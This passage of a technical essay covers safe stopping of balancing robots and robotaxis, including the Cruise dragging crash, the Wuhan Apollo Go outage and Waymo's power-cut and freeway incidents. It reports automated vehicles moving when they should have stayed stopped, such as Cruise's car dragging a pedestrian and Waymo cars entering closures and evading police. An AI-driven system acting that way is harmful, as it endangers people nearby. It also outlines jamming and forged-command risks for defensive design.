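On recordings from the real robot, the monitor identified 94.1 per cent of the moments when a stop would fail, but raised false alarms at 30.0 per cent of those when it would succeed. In simulation, a more cautious setting caught more than 99 per cent of dangerous moments but raised false alarms at 38 per cent of safe ones. Sun and colleagues argue that the 99 per cent figure satisfies safety integrity level (SIL) 2. That claim is too strong, because a SIL applies to the whole protective function, including its sensors, computer and motors. The monitor also caught only about 75 per cent of dangerous moments when the researchers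 simulated a floor with more grip, on which a sudden stop can tip the robot over its own feet.

### What to do with a load

A robot arm can keep holding a part after a stop if its gripper stays closed without power. For a balancing robot, the load also affects balance. Suppose a 50-kilogram robot holds a 10-kilogram box 40 centimetres in front of its own centre of mass. The box moves the combined centre of mass forward by almost 7 centimetres, and the robot leans back to compensate. If the gripper opens during a stop, the centre of mass jumps back by the same distance while the robot is trying to stand still. The falling box may also hit someone.

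The robot should usually keep hold of its load by default and lower it as it sits down. If the gripper has trapped a hand, however, the robot has to let go, even at some risk to its balance. A single stop command can't distinguish these cases, so the robot needs a separate release control or a sensor for trapped fingers. Published tests provide little evidence about heavy loads, and the object in the Siemens cell was only a one-inch cube.

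### Wireless stops and jamming

A walking robot can't trail a cable through a factory, so an emergency stop button elsewhere in the room has to signal it by radio. If the button transmitted only when somebody pressed it, a broken radio could go unnoticed until the emergency. Instead, the button usually sends messages continuously to confirm that the robot may move, and the robot stops if they cease. This applies the de-energise-to-trip principle to a radio link.

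Ding and colleagues tested it by interrupting the link three times in each of four ways, such as switching off the wireless access point. The robot reached a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. That is encouraging, but twelve successes are compatible with a true failure rate of about one in five at the 95 per cent confidence level.

The time a robot waits before reacting to missed messages is a compromise. Suppose messages arrive every 40 milliseconds and the link loses 5 per cent of them at random. If the robot stops after three consecutive missed messages, it will stop needlessly about eleven times an hour. If it waits for five, it will stop needlessly about once every day and a half, but it will move for an extra 80 milliseconds in a real emergency. Frequent false stops also tempt staff to bypass the protection.

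Real radio interference comes in bursts, and an attacker who jams the signal deliberately can stop the robot. Letting the robot carry on without a signal would be worse, because a jammer could then disable the stop button. The designer has to accept unwanted stops and make them safe, so the robot should use stairs or lift a heavy object only if it can stop safely partway through.

A second radio link on another frequency makes jamming harder. Sabouri recommends sending messages over several links at once, because switching links after a failure can take about two seconds and a robot on difficult terrain may need the new link within 200 milliseconds. A strong jammer may still block every link. A button on the robot would keep working, but someone would have to approach a machine that might fall.

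Forged messages are more dangerous than jamming because they could keep the robot moving after somebody has pressed the button. The safety protocol in the Siemens cell, PROFIsafe, numbers its messages and adds a checksum. These detect accidental errors, but an attacker who knows the format can calculate a valid checksum, so the link also needs cryptographic authentication. According to Sabouri, encrypting and authenticating each message typically adds only 1 to 3 milliseconds, but setting up a new secure connection can take 100 to 150 milliseconds, so the robot should have its backup connections ready before it starts walking.

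### Withdrawn permission, faults and hazards

People stop robots for different reasons, and one response doesn't suit them all. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, distinguishes withdrawn authority from a fault or a hazard, and notes that a safe action can still be unauthorised. If a supervisor cancels a job while a robot is safely carrying a box, freezing immediately could create a danger.

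For a humanoid robot, the approved exits might look like this:

| Reason | Example | Exit |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Someone walks through the light curtain | Stop approaching the person at once, keep balance and hold the load |
| Fault | A knee motor is overheating | Sit down while the knee still works, then cut the power |
| Withdrawn permission | The supervisor cancels the job | Put the load down at an approved place, then stand or sit |
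| Suspected attack | The planner sends commands that nobody authorised | Disconnect the planner, sit down under the protected balance controller, then cut the power |

More than one reason to stop can apply at once. If a person enters the cell while the robot is putting down a box after a cancelled job, the robot has to respond to the hazard first. The gentle stop used when permission is withdrawn also becomes a weakness if staff withdrew permission because they no longer trust the planner, since an intruder could use the extra seconds. In that case, the planner must have no part in the stop, even if the box ends up in the wrong place.

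Imrell, Miotto and colleagues (2026), in *RobResilience*, tested rules for deciding whether a robot under attack should keep operating, using a simulated PR2, a two-armed robot on wheels. The robot continued if the attack had not compromised any device essential to its task and its performance remained acceptable. Otherwise, it looked for a remedy, such as isolating the affected device. If none would work, the rules called for a safe state or a halt. A wheeled robot can usually halt easily, but on a balancing robot the compromised device might be the gyroscope it needs in order to stop.

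Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing authorisation at random points during tests and comparing the result with the approved exit. Random tests can miss short dangerous periods, though. If a stop would fail during only 2 per cent of the work cycle, 50 random tests have a 36 per cent chance of missing every such moment. Testers should therefore add trials while the robot is lifting, turning or changing feet. Gill-Lakhowal also recommends recording how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors and who approved the exit.

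### What the standards and the law require

ISO 10218:2025, the current standard for industrial robots, requires emergency and protective stops. The 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect the robot's safety. But Ding and colleagues point out that the standard assumes a robot becomes safe by stopping or losing power. The proposal for a new standard, published by Britain's standards body BSI, adds that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, and that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots.

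The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, according to ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. In June 2026 it was a committee draft under consultation, with the enquiry and approval stages still ahead, so its detailed stopping and security requirements could still change. DIN, Germany's standards body, began a project in March to adopt the text as a European and German standard, according to its *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*.

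The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It leaves out robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator, which would rule out many of the remotely driven four-legged robots in Sabouri's survey. It also excludes potentially explosive environments, although companies use such robots for inspection at oil and gas sites. A second part will cover how companies integrate the robots into their workplaces.

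The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) sets binding requirements from 20 January 2027. Until then, the 2006 Machinery Directive governs new machines. Both require an emergency stop to halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. A stop that makes a balancing robot fall onto a bystander would create such a risk. If a machine keeps its power on after an operational stop, it must monitor and maintain the stopped condition.

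For wireless control, the directive requires an automatic stop when a machine no longer receives correct control signals. The Regulation instead requires that a failed or faulty connection not lead to a hazardous situation. A robot on a staircase could therefore take one more step to reach a landing, if the manufacturer can show that this is safer than stopping at once.

The Regulation requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and intentional corruption. The machine must collect evidence of interventions in that software and, where the risks warrant it, its control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. A manufacturer that runs the stop receiver, the balance controller and the AI planner on one ordinary computer would find it hard to show that its robot meets these requirements. But the Regulation does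 not specify how a robot should sit down, how long it may take or which sensors it may rely on during an attack. Until the new standard is finished, each manufacturer has to justify those choices in its own risk assessment.

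## The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, 2023: a vehicle that stopped and moved again

A car is easier to stop than a walking robot because it stays upright when its power fails, but it can stop in a traffic lane, on a railway line or on top of somebody. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath.

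The car carried out its programmed response to a collision, but its software had misjudged the type of collision. The engineers who investigated found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. There was no cyberattack, but an attacker who falsifies sensor readings could cause the same kind of misjudgment.

Most of the public evidence comes from a filing by Cruise (2024) to California's utilities commission. It contains a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and GM hired, and a technical annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combines the timelines from both documents and recommends assuming that they present Cruise as favourably as possible. Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, criticises Cruise for blacking out much of the annex, including the number of cameras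 on the car.

### From the first impact to the final stop

The robotaxi, which had no passengers, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars set off across the junction. A woman was walking on the pedestrian crossing on the far side, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She cleared the robotaxi's lane and then stopped in front of the Nissan.

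| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps into the crossing | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | Its front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
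| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Braking |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her | Rising to at most 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | Traction control responds to a slipping wheel | Still moving |
| 5.8 | The software registers a wheel problem and begins to stop the car | Slowing |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

The Nissan's driver fled. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided the woman completely if it had commanded braking as she landed in its lane, but it did so about half a second later. A human driver would probably have hit her too, since people take more than a second to react even to a hazard they expect. Koopman objects that the annex treats the car as a superior machine at some points and as an ordinary driver at others.

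The car also had earlier warnings. It had tracked the woman for about 36 seconds, and almost five seconds before it hit her, its predictions for her and the Nissan were consistent with the two colliding. But the planning software checked only whether either of them would enter the robotaxi's path. Koopman adds that the car more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane, which may have broken California's rules on approaching pedestrians.

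### Why the car pulled over

When an automated vehicle cannot continue its trip, it has to reach a minimal risk condition. California defines this as a low-risk condition that the vehicle enters automatically when its driving system fails or when a human driver does not take over on request. Koopman points out that, despite its name, this condition may not be the safest option, because the vehicle engineering body SAE requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash.

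Cruise's cars had several ways to reach this condition. With a moderate fault, a car would pull over. If it lost part of its main driving system, it would slow gradually while avoiding places such as junctions. If it lost the whole system, it would stop quickly in its lane.

Leaving the lane is usually safer than stopping in it because other drivers may not expect a stationary car. Exponent cites reaction times of 2 to 3 seconds for unexpected hazards at night. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly, at 0.7 g, needs about 37 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 150 metres from 70 mph. A car at the kerb also leaves room for buses and fire engines. Cruise had faced heavy criticism for robotaxis that blocked traffic, and Koopman suggests the criticism may have encouraged the company to clear the lane quickly.

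After a collision, the software chose a response based on its estimate of the severity. In this case, the vehicle should have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was, but the software classified the impact as a side collision, which it treated as less severe. The vehicle was stationary for about a twentieth of a second before it began to pull over.

### The information that was missing

The collision software estimated the point of impact from the last tracked position of the object the car had hit. By then the woman was lying so close to the car that its laser sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore calculated her position as beside the car instead of in front of it.

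The collision software was wrong about the pedestrian's position. Better recognition of pedestrians would not have corrected this, because the software already treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible person.

The car's map also mislabelled the edge of the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, where its rules allowed it to stop. With a correct map, it would apparently have remained stopped even after misjudging the impact.

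While the car was moving, a camera on its left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them. Her body also resisted the car's movement, which made a wheel slip. According to Luu's notes on the investigation, the car's systems attributed the difference in wheel speeds to a failed sensor. The car stopped because of this false diagnosis and could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

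Exponent calls this last manoeuvre an immediate stop, but Koopman argues that it was the gradual kind, and the timing supports him. The car took three seconds to stop. Even if it began braking at its peak speed of 7.7 mph, its average deceleration was about 0.12 g, roughly a quarter of the first stop's 0.44 g.

### Holding position until there is evidence that moving is safe

Cruise's software allowed the car to move unless it had identified a reason to stay. After an unexplained impact, or when its sensors give conflicting readings of what is nearby, a car should instead stay stopped until it has positive evidence that moving is safe. Similarly, a de-energise-to-trip system lets a plant run only while the permitting signal is present.

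A car's sensors may be unable to see the space beneath it, so an empty reading isn't enough to establish that nobody is there. It also helps to account for everyone the car was tracking before the impact. If a person a few metres away disappears from tracking just as the car hits something, the software should assume she is under the car until a camera or a human finds her elsewhere. Koopman similarly argues that the position of every vulnerable road user should be unambiguous before the car moves.

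A remote operator could also have provided the evidence. Cruise's assistance centre in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. According to interview notes, one operator described audible bumps and the pedestrian being "flung onto hood of AV", although Quinn Emanuel could not interview that operator. If the car had waited, the operator would probably have needed another 20 or 30 seconds to review the pictures and decide.

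On a city street, that wait is usually worthwhile. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that pulling over would seriously injure somebody under the car, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that waiting 30 seconds would lead to a serious crash from behind. Moving is then 500 times as likely to cause serious harm. These numbers are only illustrative, but waiting would still be the better choice if the risk from behind were a hundred times higher.

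An attack may compromise the remote link. At least on an ordinary street, the car needs few checks before it can safely accept an instruction to stay where it is. It should authenticate any instruction to move, and refuse it if its own sensors still suggest that somebody is underneath. If the link fails, the car should wait for people to arrive. Waiting does more harm if one fault makes many cars stop at the same time, as happened in Wuhan in 2026.

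Cruise's own remedy supports the case for keeping a stopped vehicle in place. In November 2023 the company recalled the software in 950 cars and reported that the updated version would have kept the car stationary in this crash.

### Fire, a railway crossing and a motorway

A car with a fire inside it does not usually need to move. It can unlock its doors, tell passengers to leave and call the fire service. If somebody is underneath, lifting the car is safer than driving it off them. San Francisco's firefighters freed the woman this way with heavy rescue equipment, after asking the remote operator to keep the car still. The rule needs an exception for when a fire outside traps the passengers, such as a burning lorry blocking the doors. The car should then creep away from the heat, in the direction its sensors cover best.

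Holding position on a railway crossing could kill everyone if a train is coming, including a person under the car. The car should move the shortest distance that clears the track, at walking pace. However, a wrong map or a forged location could make the software wrongly place the car on a crossing, so this exception to holding position should require a second source, such as a camera view of the rails or the warning lights. It is better still for the car not to enter a crossing until there is room on the other side.

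The decision is harder in a live motorway lane, because staying and moving may both be dangerous. Suppose a stationary car has a 1 in 20 chance of a serious crash within 30 seconds, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of having trapped a person. Moving to the hard shoulder is then 50 times less likely to cause serious harm than staying. But if the car was tracking somebody beside a broken-down vehicle just before the impact, the chance that it has trapped a person could be far higher than 1 in 20, and it should stay where it is with its hazard lights on.

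If the vehicle does move again, it should go slowly and brake hard at the first sign that something is resisting the wheels. In San Francisco, traction control responded five seconds before the final stop. The dragging would have been shorter if the car had treated that response as a sign that someone might be trapped, instead of waiting for an apparent wheel fault.

An impact with a clear explanation calls for less caution. If another car bumps the robotaxi from behind and every nearby pedestrian is still in view, the robotaxi can pull over at once.

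### What Cruise told officials

The car automatically sent Cruise's staff a 3-second video and then a 14-second one, neither of which showed the dragging. The full 45-second video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system did not alert anyone until it had processed all the car's other data, more than four hours later. An automatic incident recording should run until the vehicle has stopped for good, and the system should send it to staff before processing other data.

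A Cruise director worked out from the remote-assistance data that the car had moved with the woman underneath, and posted this to colleagues at 3:45 a.m. Senior leaders discussed it that morning. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees had been told before the company briefed officials on 3 October, though some of the people who gave the briefings said they did not know at the time.

Cruise planned to play the full video and answer questions. While preparing for the call with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, a company lawyer called the second movement the "biggest issue". The briefers did not raise it in any of the meetings.

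| Officials | Video on 3 October | What Cruise told them about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Full video, with connection problems | Nothing |
| NHTSA | Froze or went blank, so they did not see all of it | Nothing |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and Highway Patrol | Disputed | Nothing |
| California Public Utilities Commission, by telephone | None | Nothing |
| City transport, police and fire departments | Full video several times, with no problems | Confirmed it when officials asked |

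The connection problems came from the presenter's home computer. At least two attendees at the NHTSA meeting said he also paused the video after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. Someone there said that moving was "the last thing you would want to do" when a person was trapped under the car. Attendees disagree about who said this. Nobody from Cruise explained that the car had moved with the person under it.

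Most of the Cruise staff at the DMV meeting recalled playing the full video, with interruptions. The DMV maintains that the footage ended at the first stop, and a forensic check of the presenter's computer could not determine which account was correct. After the meeting, a company lawyer wrote to a colleague that "no regulator has really clued in" about the second movement, according to Luu's notes. The city officials noticed the second movement as soon as they saw the video play properly.

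Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon. About an hour later, it filed a written report that left out the pull-over and the dragging, although NHTSA had asked for "post-crash details" in its order. A paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging had drafted the report, and a senior lawyer and the communications director had approved it. In a second report about a week later, Cruise stated that there were no updates. It included the dragging only in its third report, in early November, after GM urged Cruise to be more complete.

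The company also kept the rest of its fleet on the road. On 3 October, safety engineers asked whether to ground the cars until they had a fix. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided against it, and the chief executive reportedly called the crash an "edge case". The driverless cars carried passengers in California for another three weeks, with their response to collisions unchanged.

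### The suspension, the penalties and the question of intent

On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation in California. It cited the car's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose the second movement, which the department had learned about from another agency. Cruise then paused driverless operations everywhere. Koopman argues that the poor disclosure, more than the crash, forced the shutdown.

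The financial penalties were smaller:

- **NHTSA:** Cruise agreed to a civil penalty of $1.5 million in September 2024. Under the NHTSA consent order, it also confirmed that it had amended four incomplete crash reports. Fortune (2024) reports that it had to submit a plan for improving its compliance.
- **Justice Department:** In November 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000 under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, according to Claims Journal (2024).
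- **California Public Utilities Commission:** In December 2023, the commission ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be sanctioned for withholding information for 15 days. Cruise offered $75,000 the following month to settle the case.

In January 2024, Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence so far did not establish that Cruise's employees had intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and a lack of coordination. Its best argument was that Cruise had little reason to hide the dragging from the DMV while sending the full video to NHTSA and showing it to the city. But Quinn Emanuel had not interviewed any regulators, and it heard accounts that an employee said "we dodged a bullet" after the DMV meeting.

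Smith argues that Cruise came to mislead the public intentionally. Its communications staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped completely right after the impact, even after senior members of the team knew that it had moved again.

Cruise later admitted more than Quinn Emanuel had found. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise was criminally charged with giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Because the admission concerns the record given to NHTSA, it does not settle whether anyone meant to mislead the DMV on 3 October. The main evidence on that question is still the attendees' conflicting memories.

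## The Apollo Go fleet in Wuhan, 2026: a hundred vehicles stopping at once

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis run by Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu, stopped in traffic in the Chinese city of Wuhan. A single robotaxi that loses its network after a crash can usually wait for people to arrive, but in Wuhan some passengers waited nearly two hours. Nobody has published evidence of an attack, but an intruder who reached a system that all the cars depend on might be able to stop them deliberately.

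### The evening of 31 March

Police began receiving reports of blocked roads at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic police officer for the figure of at least 100 cars. Police reported no injuries, although online videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

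*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes how passenger Lu Guanggu's car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. Lu tried repeatedly to reach customer service. After about 30 minutes, an automated message gave the cause as a "network issue". The doors could be opened, but Lu stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car SOS system responded, so it could apparently still drive. The trip normally takes 20 minutes but took almost two hours.

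Other passengers had mixed success getting help. One waited ten minutes, pressed the SOS button and reached an employee within seconds, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a Chinese article on the service's return. Another had to ring the hotline more than 20 times because the system hung up on every SOS call, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. Passing traffic police rescued a third, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. The help desk seems to have been overloaded, though a failing telephone link would have looked much the same to passengers.

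### What is known about the cause

The police gave a "system failure" as their preliminary finding, without saying which system had failed. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central systems was more likely than a failure of the driving software. Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) suspected either cloud communication or a flaw in the algorithms. By July, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary, was stating as fact, without giving a source, that the cars had lost their cloud connection and stopped where they were as a programmed precaution.

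A Wuhan transport official promised on 2 April that the authorities would publish their findings. In late July, neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). FintecDaily found in early September that Baidu still had not. Apollo Go updated its terms of use in August to list network failures, hacking and power cuts among the risks that passengers accept, but such a general disclaimer is not evidence about what happened in March.

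Other operators need to know why the cars stopped because the remedy depends on the cause. If a faulty command stopped them, operators need to control who and what can send commands, but if the cars stopped because they lost a signal, they need to be able to get off the road without it. Until somebody publishes the cause, operators have to prepare for both.

### The permit freeze

China's regulators stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles in April. The freeze kept companies from adding robotaxis, starting new tests or entering new cities, according to unnamed sources cited in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Three government agencies also told cities with robotaxis to review their safety. But Caixin Global (2026) reported in May that operators were expanding their fleets, perhaps under permits they already held.

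The freeze has since ended in at least some cities. Permits gradually resumed after an industry-wide review finished in late June, and one of the first let Momenta run trials in Shenzhen. In October, the carmaker Xpeng received a licence to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026). Apollo Go was back in three Wuhan districts by early August, but FintecDaily reports that it avoided the busy centre.

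China also approved a mandatory safety standard for highly automated vehicles on 30 July, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. 潘 (2026), in *自动驾驶“强标”获批！跑一亿公里也不算数？*, explains that manufacturers will have to submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by test evidence, and update it when they enlarge the fleet, add an operating area or change the software. Updating it for a larger fleet is useful because a stopping rule that was acceptable for ten cars may not be acceptable for a thousand. According to 数智研究社, the June draft also required a car to use its own systems to handle lost communications or failed remote assistance.

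### Why a hundred stops are different

Stopping in a traffic lane can be a tolerable minimal risk condition for one car, because other drivers can steer round it and the company can send someone to collect it. Neither can be assumed when a common-cause failure stops many cars at once.

Suppose a city has 1,000 stretches of road and an ambulance's route uses 20 of them. One car stopped at a random place has a 2 per cent chance of being on that route. If 100 cars stop at random places, the chance that at least one is on the route is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. The ambulance can drive past a stopped car on a wide road, but on a narrow one it has to turn back, and the detour may be blocked too.

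Remote staff face a similar jump in demand. Suppose each of 100 cars needs three minutes of an operator's attention every two hours. That comes to 150 minutes of work an hour, so a team of five has twice the capacity it needs. If all 100 cars stop together, the same five people need an hour to deal with them all. Dealing with every car within ten minutes would take 34 people, most of whom would have little to do on an ordinary day.

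People in the street can do little to move the cars. The driver of a broken-down car can release the brake and steer while others push, but a police officer beside an empty robotaxi usually needs the company's help to move it. When many cars stop at once, the company is also answering calls about all the others.

### The San Francisco power cut

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 left much better records of these problems. A fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune (2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, designs its cars to treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a request to remote staff to confirm that it can go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But from about 5 p.m., requests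 arrived much faster than usual, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for an answer.

Waymo (2026) told California's utilities commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about two per car. More than 96 per cent ended when the car drove on by itself. The company says the count includes stops in ordinary congestion, so fewer must have been caused by waiting for staff.

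City records show that the stops disrupted emergency services. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, against six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, although the city had sent two messages telling companies to keep their cars out of the area. Emergency dispatchers rang Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

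Waymo maintains that its cars had no notable trouble at dark traffic signals in the first hours. But at about 2:20 p.m., firefighters arriving at the substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to spend time moving it. Waymo suspended its ride service at 5:55 p.m. This stopped new trips, but the cars already on the road still had to go somewhere, and the largest number of reports came between 6 and 8 p.m.

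Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and it can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there request help less often. This should help in the next power cut if the cars can receive the message. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the cars could not have received remote assistance if the power cut had knocked out all wireless communications. The San Francisco incident would then have looked more like the suspected failure in Wuhan.

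### A command that stops every car

An operator needs a way to stop many cars quickly because a faulty software update, for example, could make a whole fleet dangerous. During the power cut, Waymo used a milder command, telling its cars to pull over and park, and then brought them back to their depots in waves.

An intruder with the right account could use the same kind of command to block a city, perhaps during a large fire. If the Wuhan cars stopped because they lost their connection to the cloud, anyone who disabled the cloud service could stop them again without sending a command. An operator that suspects an intruder in its control plane should be able to disconnect the cars, but if they depend on the cloud in this way, disconnecting them would leave them standing in traffic.

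A single "stop" command is too crude for all these purposes. An operator could define four:

| Command | What each car does | When it is useful | Harm if an intruder sends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| End service | Finishes its trip and takes no new passengers | A minor fault | Lost fares |
| Clear the road | Drives to a depot or a legal parking place | A power cut or a large fire | Interrupted trips and crowded depots |
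| Pull over | Stops at the nearest place out of traffic | A serious fault that leaves steering and sensors usable | Stranded passengers and blocked kerbs |
| Stop in lane | Brakes and stays where it is | Steering or sensors that nobody can trust | Blocked roads and rear-end collisions |

The more harm a command can do, the fewer cars it should reach at once. The operator could sign each command cryptographically, name the cars or zone it applies to, and give it an expiry time so that nobody can record and resend it the next day. The cars would reject any other command. One robotaxi on an ordinary street can accept an instruction to stay put with few checks, but commands to a fleet need stricter checks because a forged one would cause a hundred obstructions as easily as one.

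Limiting how many cars one command can stop slows the response to a real emergency. If each stop-in-lane command covers 20 cars and the operator can send one a minute, a fleet of 1,000 takes 50 minutes to stop. Installing updates in stages reduces this problem, because if only 100 cars have the faulty version, five commands are enough. But with staged updates, fixes for known dangers also take longer to reach every car, unless the operator makes an exception for urgent ones.

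### Getting off the road without the network

The most useful remedy for Wuhan would have been a car that could leave the traffic lane by itself, as Zhu also told Wang. An elevated road may have no hard shoulder, so the car has to continue to the next exit. If that is 2 kilometres away, it needs to drive for three minutes at 40 kilometres an hour, using a stored map and its own sensors. After an unexplained impact, the car should still stay where it is, as the Cruise crash showed. If it loses its connection without an impact, it usually has no reason to stop at once.

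This capability costs money to develop and test, and a car may reach a confusing junction without access to human help. The operator has to decide how long a car may drive without that help. It could store a list of suitable stopping places in every car, leaving out tunnels, hospital entrances and the roads around fire stations.

Cars that lose the same service should pull over at different times, because otherwise they will all need the same kerb space at once. Each could wait a random time of up to ten minutes before pulling over. A hundred cars would then leave the traffic at about ten a minute, and if the connection returned after four minutes, about 60 of them would never have to stop. The delay means a few more minutes of driving without remote supervision, so a car with a fault in its own steering or sensors should not wait.

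Some cars will still end up in the wrong place, and firefighters or police will need to move them. San Francisco's firefighters first try hand signals. If that doesn't work, they speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone, and an employee tries to move the car remotely. The company may release the car to the firefighters only if that fails. Most of these steps depend on the network and on an employee who is free to answer.

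A manual release should therefore work at the car, without the company's help. Making one that is both quick and secure is hard. A key that fits every car is quick to use, but a thief who stole one could use it on any car. A separate code for each car is safer, but firefighters would have to get it from the company, perhaps through the hotline that kept them waiting in December. One compromise is a common key that raises an alarm when used and limits the car to walking pace, so that a thief could still move a car, but not far or fast.

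Even with such a key, moving the cars takes firefighters away from the fire. City officials and Waymo agreed at a hearing, according to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA), that the company relied too much on first responders to move its cars. Companies could instead pay for more remote staff and recovery crews. Few will keep 34 operators on duty when they normally need three, but they can train other employees to help at short notice, keep a separate line for emergency dispatchers, and deal first with the cars that block ambulances. SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and to have companies test them in exercises with the city. Waymo had some warning that it needed better preparation, because on 8 June 2025 dispatchers had called its hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without an effective response.

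### Moving when told to stop

Waymo's cars stood still instead of clearing the road during the power cut, but California's DMV acted in November 2026 because they had moved when they should have stopped or stayed out. On 5 November, three of the company's cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, another tried to get round Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break to slow the vehicles behind them. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips nationwide, for the second time that year.

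*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that two recalls followed, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns incidents involving closed freeway lanes. Waymo counted eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. For now, the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. The other recall concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police directed them by hand. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a fix.

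Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. This is strong evidence about ordinary driving, but a car could still ignore an officer who is keeping traffic away from a wreck, and such situations are too rare for those failures to affect the average much.

After the power cut, Waymo wanted its cars to cross dark junctions "more decisively". There is no evidence that this caused the November incidents, but greater decisiveness can make cars more likely to move when they should wait. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 uncertain situations, and the cars should go in 900 and stay in 100. With a cautious setting, they wait needlessly in 300 cases and move wrongly in one. With a bolder setting, they wait needlessly in 30 and move wrongly in ten. Adjusting the setting reduces one error only by increasing the other. Reducing both requires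 better information, such as whether a light is dark because of a power cut and whether the person in the road is directing traffic.

An officer's signal to stop should override the planned route and any routine instruction from remote staff. It should stay in force until the officer waves the car on or somebody confirms that the officer has left, and the car should not restart just because a timer has run out. The car should also obey an officer's signal to clear the road, but only at low speed and where its own sensors show that the way is free.

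An impostor in a reflective jacket could abuse the rule to stop a car. That risk is acceptable because a person at the roadside can stop only the few cars within sight, whereas an intruder in the control plane might stop the whole fleet. A hand signal can therefore be easy to give, without the signatures, limits and expiry time that a fleet-wide command needs.

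## The Tennessee Eastman experiment and the case for joint approval

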